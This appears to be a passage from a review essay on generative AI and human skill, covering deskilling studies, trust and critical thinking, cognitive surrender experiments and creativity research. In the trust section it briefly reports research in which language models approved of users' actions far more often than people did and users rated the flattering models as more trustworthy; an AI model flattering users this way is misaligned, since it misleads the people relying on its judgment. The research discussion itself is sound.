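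Another possible explanation is that doctors began to choose which patients to examine with AI. In an invented example, doctors find adenomas in 38.4% of high-risk patients and 18.4% of low-risk ones. If half of their patients are high-risk, the overall rate is 28.4%. If they then start using AI mostly for high-risk patients, so that only a fifth of those they examine without it are high-risk, the rate without AI drops to 22.4%, even though the doctors are as skilled as before. The change in patients would have to be very large to explain the whole fall, but a smaller one could explain part of it.

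The tool was also not generative AI. It marked suspicious areas on the screen while the doctor did the rest of the examination, so the doctors may have lost a habit of watching closely rather than an ability to reason. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a report hands over much more of the work, which could make the loss bigger. But report writers, unlike a doctor watching video from a moving camera, have time to think about what the tool produces, so generative AI might have a larger effect, a smaller one or none.

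Budzyń and colleagues' study is therefore a good reason to test experienced professionals without AI periodically, but it is weak evidence that chatbots reduce their skill. A hospital could get better evidence by having its doctors work without the software on randomly chosen days for a year.

### When workers keep what they gained

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant to different agents at different times. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more customer problems per hour on average. The least skilled and experienced agents resolved 30% more, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

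Riva and colleagues report that agents kept part of their gains when system outages made the assistant unavailable. The agents must have learned something, because if they had merely copied its suggestions, they would have gone back to their old speed.

How the assistant worked may explain this. It was trained on the conversations of the company's best agents, and it suggested phrases and links to technical documents while a customer was waiting. According to a reader's notes on the paper *Generative AI at work*, an agent could paste a suggestion, edit it, ignore it, or read the linked document before writing her own reply. An agent who sees a good answer to the same complaint twenty times may well remember it.

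A developer who lets an assistant write a program sees each solution only once, and often doesn't need to understand it. In customer support, an assistant gave agents short pieces of useful knowledge that they could reuse the next day. Workers would probably learn less from the same assistant in a job where every case is different.

The outages were a natural test of how agents work without AI. The study measured their productivity, which matters a great deal in a call centre but shows little about judgment. Agents kept only part of their gain during outages, and because outages are short, the study does not show how well they would have done after months without AI. It also covers only one company. Still, it followed people doing their normal jobs over months, which is more realistic than a 35-minute programming task.

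The slight fall in quality among the best agents happened while they were using the assistant, so it isn't evidence that they lost skill. They may have accepted suggestions that were worse than their own answers. If they did this for years, they might lose the ability to give better answers themselves, and the assistant would have fewer good answers to be trained on.

### Which skills are worth keeping

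Losing a skill matters only if someone will need it. Some people think the skills AI takes over are becoming unnecessary, while others think people need them to supervise AI.

Patent drafting is a good example for the first view. Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents* reports that current and former lawyers for Google and Meta told an October 2026 conference that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-written patents to human ones in blind tests. *Vibe Patenting* (2026) compares more than a hundred AI drafts with those of a skilled human drafter, and most of the AI systems scored higher. The judge in that study was an AI, which may favour AI writing, and the in-house lawyers work or have worked for companies that build or sell AI. But if AI drafts are this good, a lawyer who can no longer write a first draft quickly by hand has lost little.

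Shen and Tamkin made a similar judgment about programming. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. They tested debugging, code reading and concepts because developers need these to check what AI has written. The group with AI fell furthest behind the other group on debugging, which is more worrying than a loss of typing speed.

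The law also requires someone to check patent drafts. Under the US patent office's 2024 guidance, lawyers remain responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, whoever or whatever wrote it (Nordqvist, 2026, *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*). A lawyer who cannot recognise a badly drafted claim cannot properly do this check, even if they sign the form.

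Requiring people to check AI output does not make their checking useful, though. Riva and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse on average than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were mainly in decisions, and people tended to help when they were better at the task than the AI. In another study they cite, workers in the top quarter for skill beat an AI agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while workers in the bottom quarter beat it in 27%. This comparison is only descriptive because the researchers estimated skill from the same scores.

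These findings support supervision by skilled people, but they also weaken the argument for keeping every skill. A supervisor who is worse than the AI may overrule it when it is right. If AI becomes better than any person at a task, human checking might add nothing, and practising the task just to check the AI would be a waste of time. Most of the 106 experiments used older, non-generative systems, so the point at which people stop helping may be different for chatbots.

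Ke and colleagues suggest deciding which competences to preserve by how important they are and how serious the consequences of lacking them would be when the system fails. As an invented example, suppose AI makes a serious mistake in one contract out of 200, and each mistake costs $100,000. A lawyer who has kept her skills catches 60% of these mistakes, while one who has lost them catches 20%. Keeping the skill saves an average of $200 per contract (40% of $100,000, divided by 200), so practice is worth doing if it costs her $100 in extra time per contract. If AI improves and makes such a mistake in only one contract out of 1,000, practice saves $40 per contract and is no longer worth the time.

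People who agree about the evidence for deskilling can still disagree about whether it matters, because they may assume different error rates in this calculation or have different jobs in mind. An undetected error in a colonoscopy does far more harm than one in a marketing email. The calculation also treats each skill separately, although some skills may be needed to learn others.

In Autor's view, AI may devalue routine knowledge work while judgment and leadership stay essential. *The AI Expertise Paradox*, in Issues in Science and Technology, mainly objects that judgment develops through years of routine work, so if AI does that work, too few people will eventually have judgment. An essay from Brookings, an American think tank, similarly warns that today's productivity gains depend on expertise that the next generation may never build.

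Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Expertise* that automation raises the expertise a job requires if it removes the simpler tasks, and lowers it if it removes the harder ones. They also argue that the same task can be simple in one occupation and hard in another. Their reasoning seems to apply within a firm too. Drafting is routine for a partner, so an AI that drafts leaves her with the more demanding work of reviewing. For a trainee, drafting may be the hardest thing she does, and without it she has little work that would teach her to review.

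It is uncertain whether trainees need to draft by hand to learn to review. The developers in Shen and Tamkin's study seem to have learned debugging by making their own mistakes, which supports the idea. The patent trial does not support it, since juniors who had drafted with AI corrected a bad draft about as well as those who had drafted without it. However, the trial included very few juniors, and three months is a small part of legal training.

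Hughes (2026), in *AI in the patent industry*, reports that firms often restrict AI tools to their most senior staff, and that many partners intend never to give trainees access for patent work. This policy gives AI to the lawyers who learned most from it in the trial, but withholds it from those whose drafts improved most with it. The trial did not detect any benefit to the latter group's skills from working without AI.

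A ban may also be hard to enforce. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. About 25% did so in the second pilot, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. A law firm could instead ask trainees to review a draft before they consult an assistant, a kind of assessment that Nordqvist suggests. The firm would then have a regular record of what trainees can do alone, whether or not the reviews improved their skills.

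## Trust in AI and critical thinking

A trainee lawyer who trusts an AI assistant may only skim its drafts, in which case she learns little from the review and does little to protect her client. How well people examine AI output depends on critical thinking, which means judging whether a claim or piece of work is sound by looking at its evidence, its assumptions and the alternatives.

Some researchers ask people whether they thought critically, some give them reasoning problems, and others show them wrong AI answers and count how many people catch the mistakes. The results may not agree, because people who consider themselves careful checkers can still miss errors.

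### From producing work to checking it

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described up to three tasks, for a total of 936 usable examples. In many of them, people verified facts that the assistant supplied instead of looking them up, or gave instructions and edited the result instead of writing the document themselves. One nurse had ChatGPT write a pamphlet for newly diagnosed diabetic patients, then compared it with her hospital's guidelines.

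Participants usually reported that critical thinking took less effort with AI than without it. They reported this in 79% of the examples for understanding and organising information, and in 55%, the lowest figure, for evaluating quality. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean less thought. Lee and colleagues point out that people may think just as much with better support, or may confuse saving effort in general with saving effort on critical thinking.

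The researchers asked participants whether they had thought critically in each example, and participants said yes for 555 of the 936. They were less likely to say yes when they were more confident in the AI's ability to do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with roughly half the odds (a log-odds coefficient of −0.69). A worker with a 60% chance of reporting critical thinking would have about a 43% chance if she rated the AI one point higher. Participants were more likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident in their own ability to do the task, and each point was associated with about 30% higher odds. Greater confidence in their ability to evaluate the output was also associated with more reports of critical thinking.

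The researchers found no relation between general trust in generative AI and critical thinking after controlling for confidence on the particular task. For example, a person can trust ChatGPT in general and still check its tax advice.

These results describe what people remembered and were willing to report about tasks they picked themselves. Before asking about critical thinking, the researchers explained it with examples such as verifying code, which may have prompted some participants to report it. The survey also didn't record whether the AI's output was correct, so it can't distinguish well-placed confidence from over-trust (more confidence than the system's reliability justifies). People tend to be confident in AI on easy tasks, and easy tasks need less checking. One participant asked ChatGPT to make a passage sound professional and didn't think about it further, which seems reasonable.

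Others had worse reasons. A sales representative with a daily quota reported having little time to ponder the results. A lack of time was mentioned by 44 participants, and 58 said they struggled to inspect the answers, for example because they didn't know the subject well enough. Another 72 had trouble improving a response even after noticing its faults. Telling people to trust AI less would do little to help any of these groups.

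### Why convincing answers escape scrutiny

People often judge a claim by cues, such as whether the source sounds expert, and analyse it carefully only when they have a reason to doubt it. Lau, Low and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* that fluent, authoritative text is one of these cues. People who don't understand a subject often write about it vaguely or clumsily, but a chatbot's wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. Shaw, a researcher quoted by Wharton Executive Education (2026), adds that AI "speaks with confidence, carries few markers of doubt" and rarely says that a subject is outside its area.

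AI advice can also make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice is wrong and people have an incentive to be accurate.

Flattery may also increase trust. Riva and colleagues cite research in which language models approved of users' actions about 50% more often than other people did, and participants rated the more flattering models as more trustworthy. But in another experiment they cite, with 1,500 people making economic decisions, a measurably flattering model still improved accuracy on questions with objective answers.

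Trust may also grow fastest among the people least able to judge AI output. In a study of professional tasks with AI agents, trust rose more after use among less skilled workers than among skilled ones. Riva and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of poor judgment, but not proof of it, because less skilled workers often have more to gain from the agent's help.

### What happens when the assistant is wrong

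Surveys can't measure how often people accept errors, because people don't know which errors they missed. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, created the errors themselves. They used problems from the Cognitive Reflection Test, where a tempting wrong answer comes to mind quickly. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents for the ball, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

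In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such problems. A randomly chosen 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer on some problems and the tempting wrong one on others, with equal confidence.

People with the chatbot consulted it on a little over half of the problems. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People who worked alone solved 45.8% of the problems, while those with the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. People with the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77% against 65% for those working alone), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

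Shaw and Nave describe "cognitive surrender", in which people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which a person deliberately hands over part of a task and stays in charge of the rest.

The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot misled people. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway, so some participants who "followed" it would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy is a better measure. Access to the chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points on problems where it was wrong, and people consulted it on 52.8% of those problems. If the chat window had no effect on people who didn't consult it, accuracy fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528) on the problems where they did. That is still a large loss, because participants could have solved many of these problems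 with a minute's thought.

The same figures also show why people keep trusting AI. If the chatbot were right a fraction p of the time and people went on using it in the same way, they would solve 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p) per cent of the problems. This equals the 45.8% they solved alone when p is about 0.36, so a chatbot that was right only 40% of the time would have helped these participants on average. At 95%, they would have solved about 69%. Uncritical acceptance does harm mainly when errors have serious consequences, or when people need to keep the skill of finding them.

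In a second experiment, a 30-second limit on each problem lowered accuracy but did not reliably change how selectively people followed the chatbot. Each participant also had to solve one randomly placed problem without the chatbot. Of those without a time limit, 46.9% got it right, almost the same as the rate among people in the first experiment who never had a chatbot. This suggests that a few minutes of AI use did not damage their unaided reasoning, but the evidence is weak because the participants came from different pools and some had barely used the chatbot before reaching that problem. In the fraction experiments, Liu and colleagues did find a drop after the assistant was removed, but their participants had just done a run of similar problems with or without help.

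Trust had more influence than intelligence on whether people consulted the chatbot, but both influenced whether they accepted its errors. In the first experiment, the odds of following a wrong answer were about 3.5 times as high for people one standard deviation higher in trust, and about a quarter as high for people one standard deviation higher on a short intelligence test.

Psychologists disagree about how to describe AI's role in thinking. Dual-process theories divide thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2, and Shaw and Nave add AI as a System 3. Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, prefer a "System 0", in which AI selects and arranges information before a person starts to think about it. The experiments don't settle the disagreement, since wrong advice would lower accuracy under either description.

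### Surveys of frequent users

The experiments concern single answers. Several surveys ask whether people who use AI a lot think less critically in general.

In the most cited study, *AI Tools in Society*, Gerlich (2025) surveyed 666 people. More frequent users of AI tools had lower critical-thinking scores and did more cognitive offloading, which statistically explained much of the link between use and scores. *AI tools may weaken critical thinking skills by encouraging cognitive offloading* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the pattern was especially strong among younger people. The journal published Gerlich's *Correction* in September 2025 because of an error in a table, so anyone quoting the paper's figures should use the corrected version.

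Statisticians call the role of offloading here mediation. Treating it as cause and effect requires assuming the order of events when the data were collected at a single time. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between AI use and offloading, and −0.5 between offloading and critical thinking. If AI use leads people to offload, and offloading weakens their thinking, the correlation between use and thinking should be 0.6 × −0.5 = −0.3. It should also be −0.3 if weak thinkers offload more and people who like to offload take up AI, so the survey data can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

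The age pattern is also ambiguous. Younger people may be more vulnerable because they are still forming their habits, but they have also had less education and work experience and may have scored lower before chatbots existed.

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) studied students' trust in generative AI as well as their use of it. They analysed responses to a 7–10 minute questionnaire from 299 science, technology, engineering and mathematics students at five North American universities. All the answers, including those on critical thinking, were self-reports on five-point scales.

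Students with one standard deviation higher trust in AI were 0.64 standard deviations higher in routine AI use. One standard deviation more use was associated with 0.66 standard deviations less reflection on their own understanding, 0.41 less critical thinking and 0.21 less need to understand why things work. Students' reported habits worsened steadily from the lightest quarter of users to the heaviest, with no sign that moderate users had better habits than light ones.

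Three of the published intervals contain errors. The paper gives the indirect link between trust and reflection as −0.39, with a 95% interval from −0.54 to −0.45, which excludes that estimate. Multiplying 0.64 by −0.66 gives −0.42 instead. The intervals for the links from need for understanding to use, and indirectly to trust, both have the wrong sign. These look like reporting slips and don't change the overall pattern, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

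The students most enthusiastic about technology, most tolerant of risk and most confident with computers used AI more and reported less engagement. Neither seniority nor experience with AI weakened the link. Choudhuri and colleagues conclude that students don't simply become careful users over time.

Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested people on seven reasoning problems, including the bat-and-ball problem, instead of relying on self-reported thinking. Participants averaged 68%. Those who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience for difficult problems tended to score lower (r = −0.36). But only 22 people took part, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.68 to 0.07. This correlation also reflects how much patience people believed they had lost, rather than how much they used AI.

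Other surveys contradict the idea that frequent use goes with carelessness. Lau and colleagues developed a 13-item questionnaire on checking AI output, learning how the models work and reflecting on the risks of relying on them. In six studies with 1,341 people in all, frequent users scored higher on it. Unlike most self-reports, the questionnaire also predicted behaviour, with higher scorers judging more accurately whether a chatbot's claims were true. Frequent users may have learned from seeing AI make mistakes, or people who find AI interesting may both use it more and read more about its faults.

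Akgun and Toker (2026), in *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, offer a way to reconcile these results. Among 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, experience with AI was related to critical thinking only through how students used it. Those who deliberately divided the work between themselves and the assistant, and who reworked its output, were more likely to report thinking critically. This is plausible but partly true by definition, because the researchers measured critical thinking with one yes-or-no question that gave evaluating AI output as an example, and people who rework output have usually evaluated it.

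### The loop from trust to dependence

Choudhuri and colleagues think trust may start the loop they call cognitive debt, in which delegation weakens ability, which leads to more delegation. A student who finds a chatbot reliable starts to use it routinely. After a while, she opens it automatically whenever she meets a difficult problem, so she seldom practises working through one herself. As her ability declines, she may also become worse at noticing the chatbot's errors, which would keep her trust high.

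Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that handing work to AI is a rational response for students in courses that reward quick, correct answers and rarely penalise shallow understanding. If so, warning them about AI's errors will not be enough to stop them.

Their survey supports only part of this account. It links trust, use and disengagement at one point in time, but it did not measure ability or follow students long enough to see whether disengagement led to more use. They also compared students by seniority and experience, but only to see whether the link between use and engagement was equally strong in each group. That doesn't test the loop, which implies that the same student becomes less engaged over the years.

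The opposite explanation is that people who dislike effortful thinking choose to use AI more. Psychologists measure enjoyment of such thinking with a scale called need for cognition, and treat it as a fairly stable trait. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who scored higher on this scale consulted the chatbot less. The results of their second experiment are less clear. One analysis compared people who used the chatbot at least twice with those who hardly used it, and the difference in need for cognition looks extremely reliable. But the analysis has roughly 2,400 degrees of freedom, far more than 485 participants allow, so it seems to have counted each person several times. In a separate analysis, the relation was in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance (p = 0.10).

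Even a clear relation would not rule out the loop, because the participants could have come to enjoy effort less during years of using AI before they came to the laboratory. Both explanations could also be true, since people who dislike effort might use AI more and then come to dislike effort more.

To find out, researchers would have to measure the same people's trust, use and unaided reasoning several times. Suppose students who later become heavy AI users average 60 on a reasoning test in their first week at university, and those who become light users average 66. If the averages a year later are still 60 and 66, heavy use has probably not widened the gap. If they are 55 and 66, heavy use may have lowered the first group's average by five points. If the students whose scores fell most then increased their use most in the second year, that would be evidence for the whole loop.

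A stressful year could still both lower a student's score and push her towards AI. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving a random half of the students a free subscription, or by requiring a random half to do regular work without AI. They would have to change the test questions each time and use more natural tasks alongside puzzles, because the bat-and-ball problem is now so well known that many students will remember the answer.

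### Making people think first

If people accept AI's answers because an answer is already in front of them, one remedy is to make them commit to their own answer first. Buçinca and colleagues tested this idea in 2021, before ChatGPT, with a system that recommended decisions. Their prompts, which they called "cognitive forcing functions", made people do things such as decide before seeing the AI's advice or wait for it.

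Lee and colleagues report that these prompts reduced over-reliance significantly more than explaining the AI's recommendation did. People who have to make a decision themselves can compare it with the AI's advice, whereas an explanation is just one more thing to accept. But according to Riva and colleagues, users liked the prompts less, so a company that added them to a chatbot could lose customers to one that didn't.

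Later evidence supports the general idea more than the specific method. Lau and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Gerlich in which unguided use of AI encouraged offloading without improving reasoning, while structured prompting reduced offloading and improved reasoning. But in the Berlin economics trial, students who had to read for ten minutes before using an AI tutor learned no more than students who could use it from the start. Teachers can also set tasks in which students assess AI output.

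Deciding first may also entrench a mistake. *Thinking Twice* (2026), a paper on nudges in decisions made with generative AI, distinguishes two ways people think harder when something conflicts with their intuition. They may step back from their first answer and consider alternatives, or look for reasons to keep it. Someone who types "10 cents" and then sees the chatbot answer "5 cents" could do either.

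Shaw and Nave tried a different remedy in a third experiment, with 450 people. Half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. This group rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other group rejected 20%. It also followed the chatbot's correct answers slightly more often, so its members were not simply more suspicious. The table shows the share of problems each group solved.

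| Group | Alone | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The bonus and feedback helped people resist wrong answers, but they helped people working alone even more. When the chatbot was wrong, people scored about 12 points lower than they did alone without the bonus and feedback, and about 19 points lower with them. The size of these gaps is uncertain because each person solved only one problem alone, but there is no sign that the bonus and feedback removed the harm from wrong answers. Participants got either both or neither, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

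Feedback of this kind is harder to provide at work than in a quiz. A lawyer may not learn for years, if ever, that a clause was defective. An employer could plant known errors in a small share of AI drafts and tell staff afterwards which ones they had missed. This would also measure how well they check. The planted errors would need to resemble the mistakes that current systems make, because staff who learned to spot only outdated errors could become confident without getting better at checking.

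## AI use and individual creativity

To find out whether AI makes people more creative, researchers first have to decide how to score ideas, and the scoring affects what they find. An idea for a new product has no answer key, so it is harder to score than a fraction problem or a legal clause whose flaws an experienced lawyer can identify.

### How researchers score creativity

Most researchers count an idea as creative if it is both novel and useful. An umbrella made of bread is novel but useless, and an ordinary black umbrella is useful but not novel. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026) reviews the standard tests of creativity. The Alternative Uses Task measures divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas. People list unusual uses for an everyday object, such as turning a pair of trousers into a flag. The Remote Associates Test measures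 convergent thinking, the ability to find the one idea that fits. People see three words, such as "shelf", "log" and "worm", and look for a word that goes with all of them ("book").

Neither test looks much like creative work. To assess work such as an advert or a business plan, researchers often ask people who know the field to give each piece a single creativity rating. Singla and colleagues warn that judges can disagree a good deal, so careful studies use more than one and report how well they agree.

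Generative AI can make work more novel without making it more useful. Wobbrock and Hiniker describe an experiment in which 36 people designed adverts both with and without generative AI. Clients and online volunteers found the AI-assisted adverts more creative and unconventional, but neither group found them more useful, and clients did not think they suited the brand any better.

Results also depend on whether researchers add up the ratings of a person's ideas or average them. Suppose one person lists three ideas that judges each rate 4 out of 5 for novelty, and another lists eight ideas each rated 2. The first has the higher average, but the second has the higher total, 16 to 12. A chatbot that supplies many ordinary ideas will therefore raise totals more easily than averages.

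### How AI could help or hurt

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *How and for Whom Using Generative AI Affects Creativity* that AI gives people more "cognitive job resources", meaning information and knowledge, along with the freedom to switch between tasks and take breaks. New ideas often combine knowledge from different fields, and a chatbot can explain an unfamiliar field in minutes. It can also take over routine work, which leaves more time and attention for the difficult part.

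AI could hurt creativity through fixation, in which people struggle to think of anything unlike an example they have just seen. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues with the image generator Midjourney. People who used it produced less varied and less original designs than people who used Google Image Search or no aid, and they often copied elements of the generated images. Google also shows people examples, so seeing examples can't be the whole explanation. The results may differ because a search returns pictures made by many people for many purposes, while an image generator returns several versions of what the user has just described.

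Generative AI may both help and hurt the same person's creativity. In *The Dual Impact of Generative AI Usage on Employee Creativity*, Chen, Xu and Liu combined an experiment with a three-wave field survey. They found that using generative AI raised people's creativity by improving their absorptive capacity, the ability to take in new knowledge and use it. But it also lowered their creativity by weakening their cognitive elaboration, which means thinking an idea through and connecting it to what they already know.

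AI use can affect creativity in opposite ways that cancel out. Suppose, hypothetically, that heavier use raises creativity by 0.2 standard deviations through absorptive capacity and lowers it by 0.2 through elaboration. A study that compared only AI use and creativity would find no overall effect, even though AI was changing how people think. People who kept the benefit and avoided the harm would gain 0.2 standard deviations.

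Chen and colleagues found that contact with other people strengthened the benefit to absorptive capacity and reduced the harm to elaboration. This may be because a colleague who asks "why would anyone buy that?" forces someone to think an idea through, whereas a chatbot will do the thinking for them.

### A week with ChatGPT at a consulting firm

Sun and colleagues tested their argument at a technology consulting firm in China in August 2023. They gave ChatGPT accounts to half of 250 employees, chosen at random, and that half used ChatGPT an average of 34 times in about a week. Direct supervisors, who did not know about the experiment, then rated how creative each employee had been that week. Two outside judges rated the employees' written suggestions for protecting staff privacy.

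| Rating (out of 5) | No ChatGPT | ChatGPT | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity at work, rated by supervisors | 3.05 | 4.14 | 1.25 |
| Novelty of suggestions, rated by outside judges | 2.78 | 3.11 | 0.35 |
| Usefulness of suggestions, rated by outside judges | 2.87 | 3.15 | 0.33 |

An effect size of 1.25 is very large for a week's access to a chatbot. Supervisors may have given credit for faster or more polished work, so it is safer to rely on the outside judges' ratings. In those ratings, the gain in usefulness was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for factors such as past performance and type of task (p = 0.14). All the ratings also cover only work people did while they had ChatGPT.

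The experiment's best-known finding is that AI boosts creativity only for employees with strong metacognitive strategies, habits such as planning a task and changing an approach that isn't working. MIT Sloan's *Does generative AI actually enhance creativity in the workplace?* (2025), a press release from the university where one of the researchers works, reports this finding.

The paper supports a weaker claim. ChatGPT raised cognitive job resources by 1.01 points on a five-point scale for employees one standard deviation above average in these habits, and by 0.26 points for those one standard deviation below, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The gain was statistically significant for employees who scored above a cutoff 0.58 points below average. If scores follow a bell curve, about five in six employees were above that cutoff, so most did not need unusually good habits to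 benefit.

These figures also describe employees' ratings of their own resources, not creativity. In a further step linking the two, Sun and colleagues estimated that extra resources explain only 0.14 of the 0.84 points that ChatGPT added to supervisors' creativity ratings after adjustment, and about half of the gain in novelty (0.12 of 0.25).

The rise in supervisors' ratings can't have been confined to the half of employees with better habits. If the other half had stayed at the control group's average of 3.05, those with better habits would have needed to average 5.23, above the scale's maximum of 5, to produce the overall average of 4.14.

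The researchers measured these habits at the end of the week, so using ChatGPT could have changed them. This probably mattered little, because the two groups' scores were similar. MIT Sloan recommends training employees in metacognition alongside AI. That may well be useful, but nobody in this experiment received training.

Rice Business, where another of the researchers works, adds that employees who rely heavily on AI may become too dependent on it and weaken the skills they need to be creative. To test this, researchers have to measure people's creativity after taking the AI away.

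### Creativity after people lose the assistant

*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with 1,100 people. In the first, 460 people listed creative uses for three objects, such as a tyre or a bottle, with two minutes for each. One group worked alone, another saw seven ready-made ideas for each object from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies for finding ideas. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute as a distraction before listing uses for a new object without AI. A language model trained on human ratings scored the originality of each idea.

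The AI did not make people's ideas more original, even while they had access to it. People who read the ready-made ideas submitted ideas that scored nearly half a point lower on a five-point scale. They would have scored better by copying, but they seem to have preferred their own ideas.

In the final round, the people who had seen strategies were less original than those who had worked alone (p = 0.009), and each person's ideas were more similar to one another. Those who had seen ready-made ideas did about as well as those who had worked alone, and they found the final round easier.

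In the second experiment, 640 people attempted three Remote Associates problems. Some saw the answer from GPT-4o, some saw words associated with each of the three clues, and the rest worked alone. Everyone then attempted two more problems without AI. People who had seen associated words had a success rate 10.6 percentage points lower than people who had worked alone (95% interval 2.7 to 18.6). People who had seen the answers did not differ significantly from those who had worked alone. The analysis seems to have treated each person's two answers as independent, so the true interval is probably somewhat wider.

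Kumar and colleagues' result looks like the opposite of the Turkish mathematics trial's, in which finished answers did more harm than hints, but the two studies gave very different kinds of guidance. The Turkish tutor responded to what a student had written, while Kumar and colleagues gave people a block of text to read under a time limit. They suggest that the extra reading may have tired people before the final round. Someone shown the answer to a word puzzle has nothing to work out, so she may learn nothing, but she may also start the next one less tired.

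People may also have become fixated on a method. In the first experiment, those who had seen strategies tended to produce final ideas that resembled their earlier ones, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.052). Someone who has just used the strategy "combine it with something else" for a shoe and a table may use it again for a bottle.

These experiments each took about ten minutes, which is too short to show whether people lose an ability. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) ran a longer one in *When ChatGPT is gone* (led by a different Liu from the fraction experiments). They asked 61 students to do two creative tasks a day for a week. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on day 1. On days 2 to 6, 31 students had ChatGPT and the other 30 did not. Everyone worked without it again on day 7, and on one more task a month after the start.

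The table shows results from a task in which students listed unusual uses for an object. Novelty is the total of two judges' ratings for all of a student's ideas. Similarity is a computer estimate of how close in meaning the group's answers were, where 1 means identical.

| Day | Novelty, control group | Novelty, ChatGPT group | Similarity, control group | Similarity, ChatGPT group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
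| 1 (nobody had AI) | 7.50 | 8.78 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 6 (ChatGPT group had AI) | 14.80 | 39.84 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 7 (nobody had AI) | 13.02 | 17.60 | 0.33 | 0.36 |

The object changed every day, so it makes sense to compare the groups within a day but not across days. On day 6, the ChatGPT group's novelty score was 2.7 times the control group's, partly because the score is a sum of ratings, which favors longer lists. On day 7, most of the advantage had gone, and the remaining difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

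The results do not support the abstract's conclusion that AI "boxes human creative capability in the long run". The former ChatGPT users returned to roughly the control group's level and, if anything, did slightly better. On day 7 judges rated them higher on the other task, proposing new features for a product, though they had also started slightly ahead on day 1. According to one table in the paper, former users also had significantly higher novelty scores on day 30 (p = 0.038), but according to the text the difference was not significant.

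The study could still have missed a loss. With about 30 students in each group, it had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if that difference was about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Five days is also a short time to lose a skill people have used since childhood.

The ChatGPT group's answers remained more alike. The gap in similarity was 0.15 on day 6, 0.03 on day 7 and 0.06 on day 30 (0.39 against 0.33). The researchers report that the day-30 gap was highly significant, but each student's answers are compared with those of many other students, which can make chance differences look more reliable than they are. The day-30 result also comes from a single object, a sponge. If the gap is real, it is a drawback for the group more than for any one student, whose ideas were as novel as anyone else's. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but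 reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar combination in short stories written with access to AI.

More recent work has not confirmed the concern that AI use reduces creativity. Gupta and Shabista (2026), in *The Generative Capacity Erosion Hypothesis*, argue that sustained AI assistance may erode people's ability to come up with ideas. They propose ways to measure this loss and make the case for studying it, but they do not report results.

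### Whether moderate use is best

In Huang's experiments, moderate use of ChatGPT led to more creative business proposals than light or heavy use. *Unlocking Creativity with Artificial Intelligence* attributes this to the variety of knowledge in people's brainstorming. In the smaller experiment, average scores for this variety were 4.30 for light use, 5.10 for moderate use and 4.57 for heavy use, according to the paper's supplement. Heavy users seem to have ended up with a narrower set of ideas than moderate users, which is what fixation would produce.

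The drop at heavy use depends partly on who judges the proposals. From moderate to heavy use in that experiment, human ratings of creativity fell by 0.63 points, or about half a standard deviation. AI ratings fell by 0.25 points, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. With about 46 people in each group, the smaller drop could easily be due to chance. The human ratings therefore show a turning point, while the AI ratings are equally consistent with a benefit that levels off.

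In *Human–AI synergy* (2025), Cristofaro and Giardino compared AI users with people who had no AI, which Huang did not do. They gave 123 product developers 90 minutes to suggest improvements to a cleaning device. One group had no AI, a moderate-use group could have up to 15 exchanges with ChatGPT, and a heavy-use group had to have at least 16. The moderate users came up with an average of 12.3 ideas, compared with 7.2 for heavy users and 3.1 for people without AI. The moderate group also had the highest scores for originality and feasibility.

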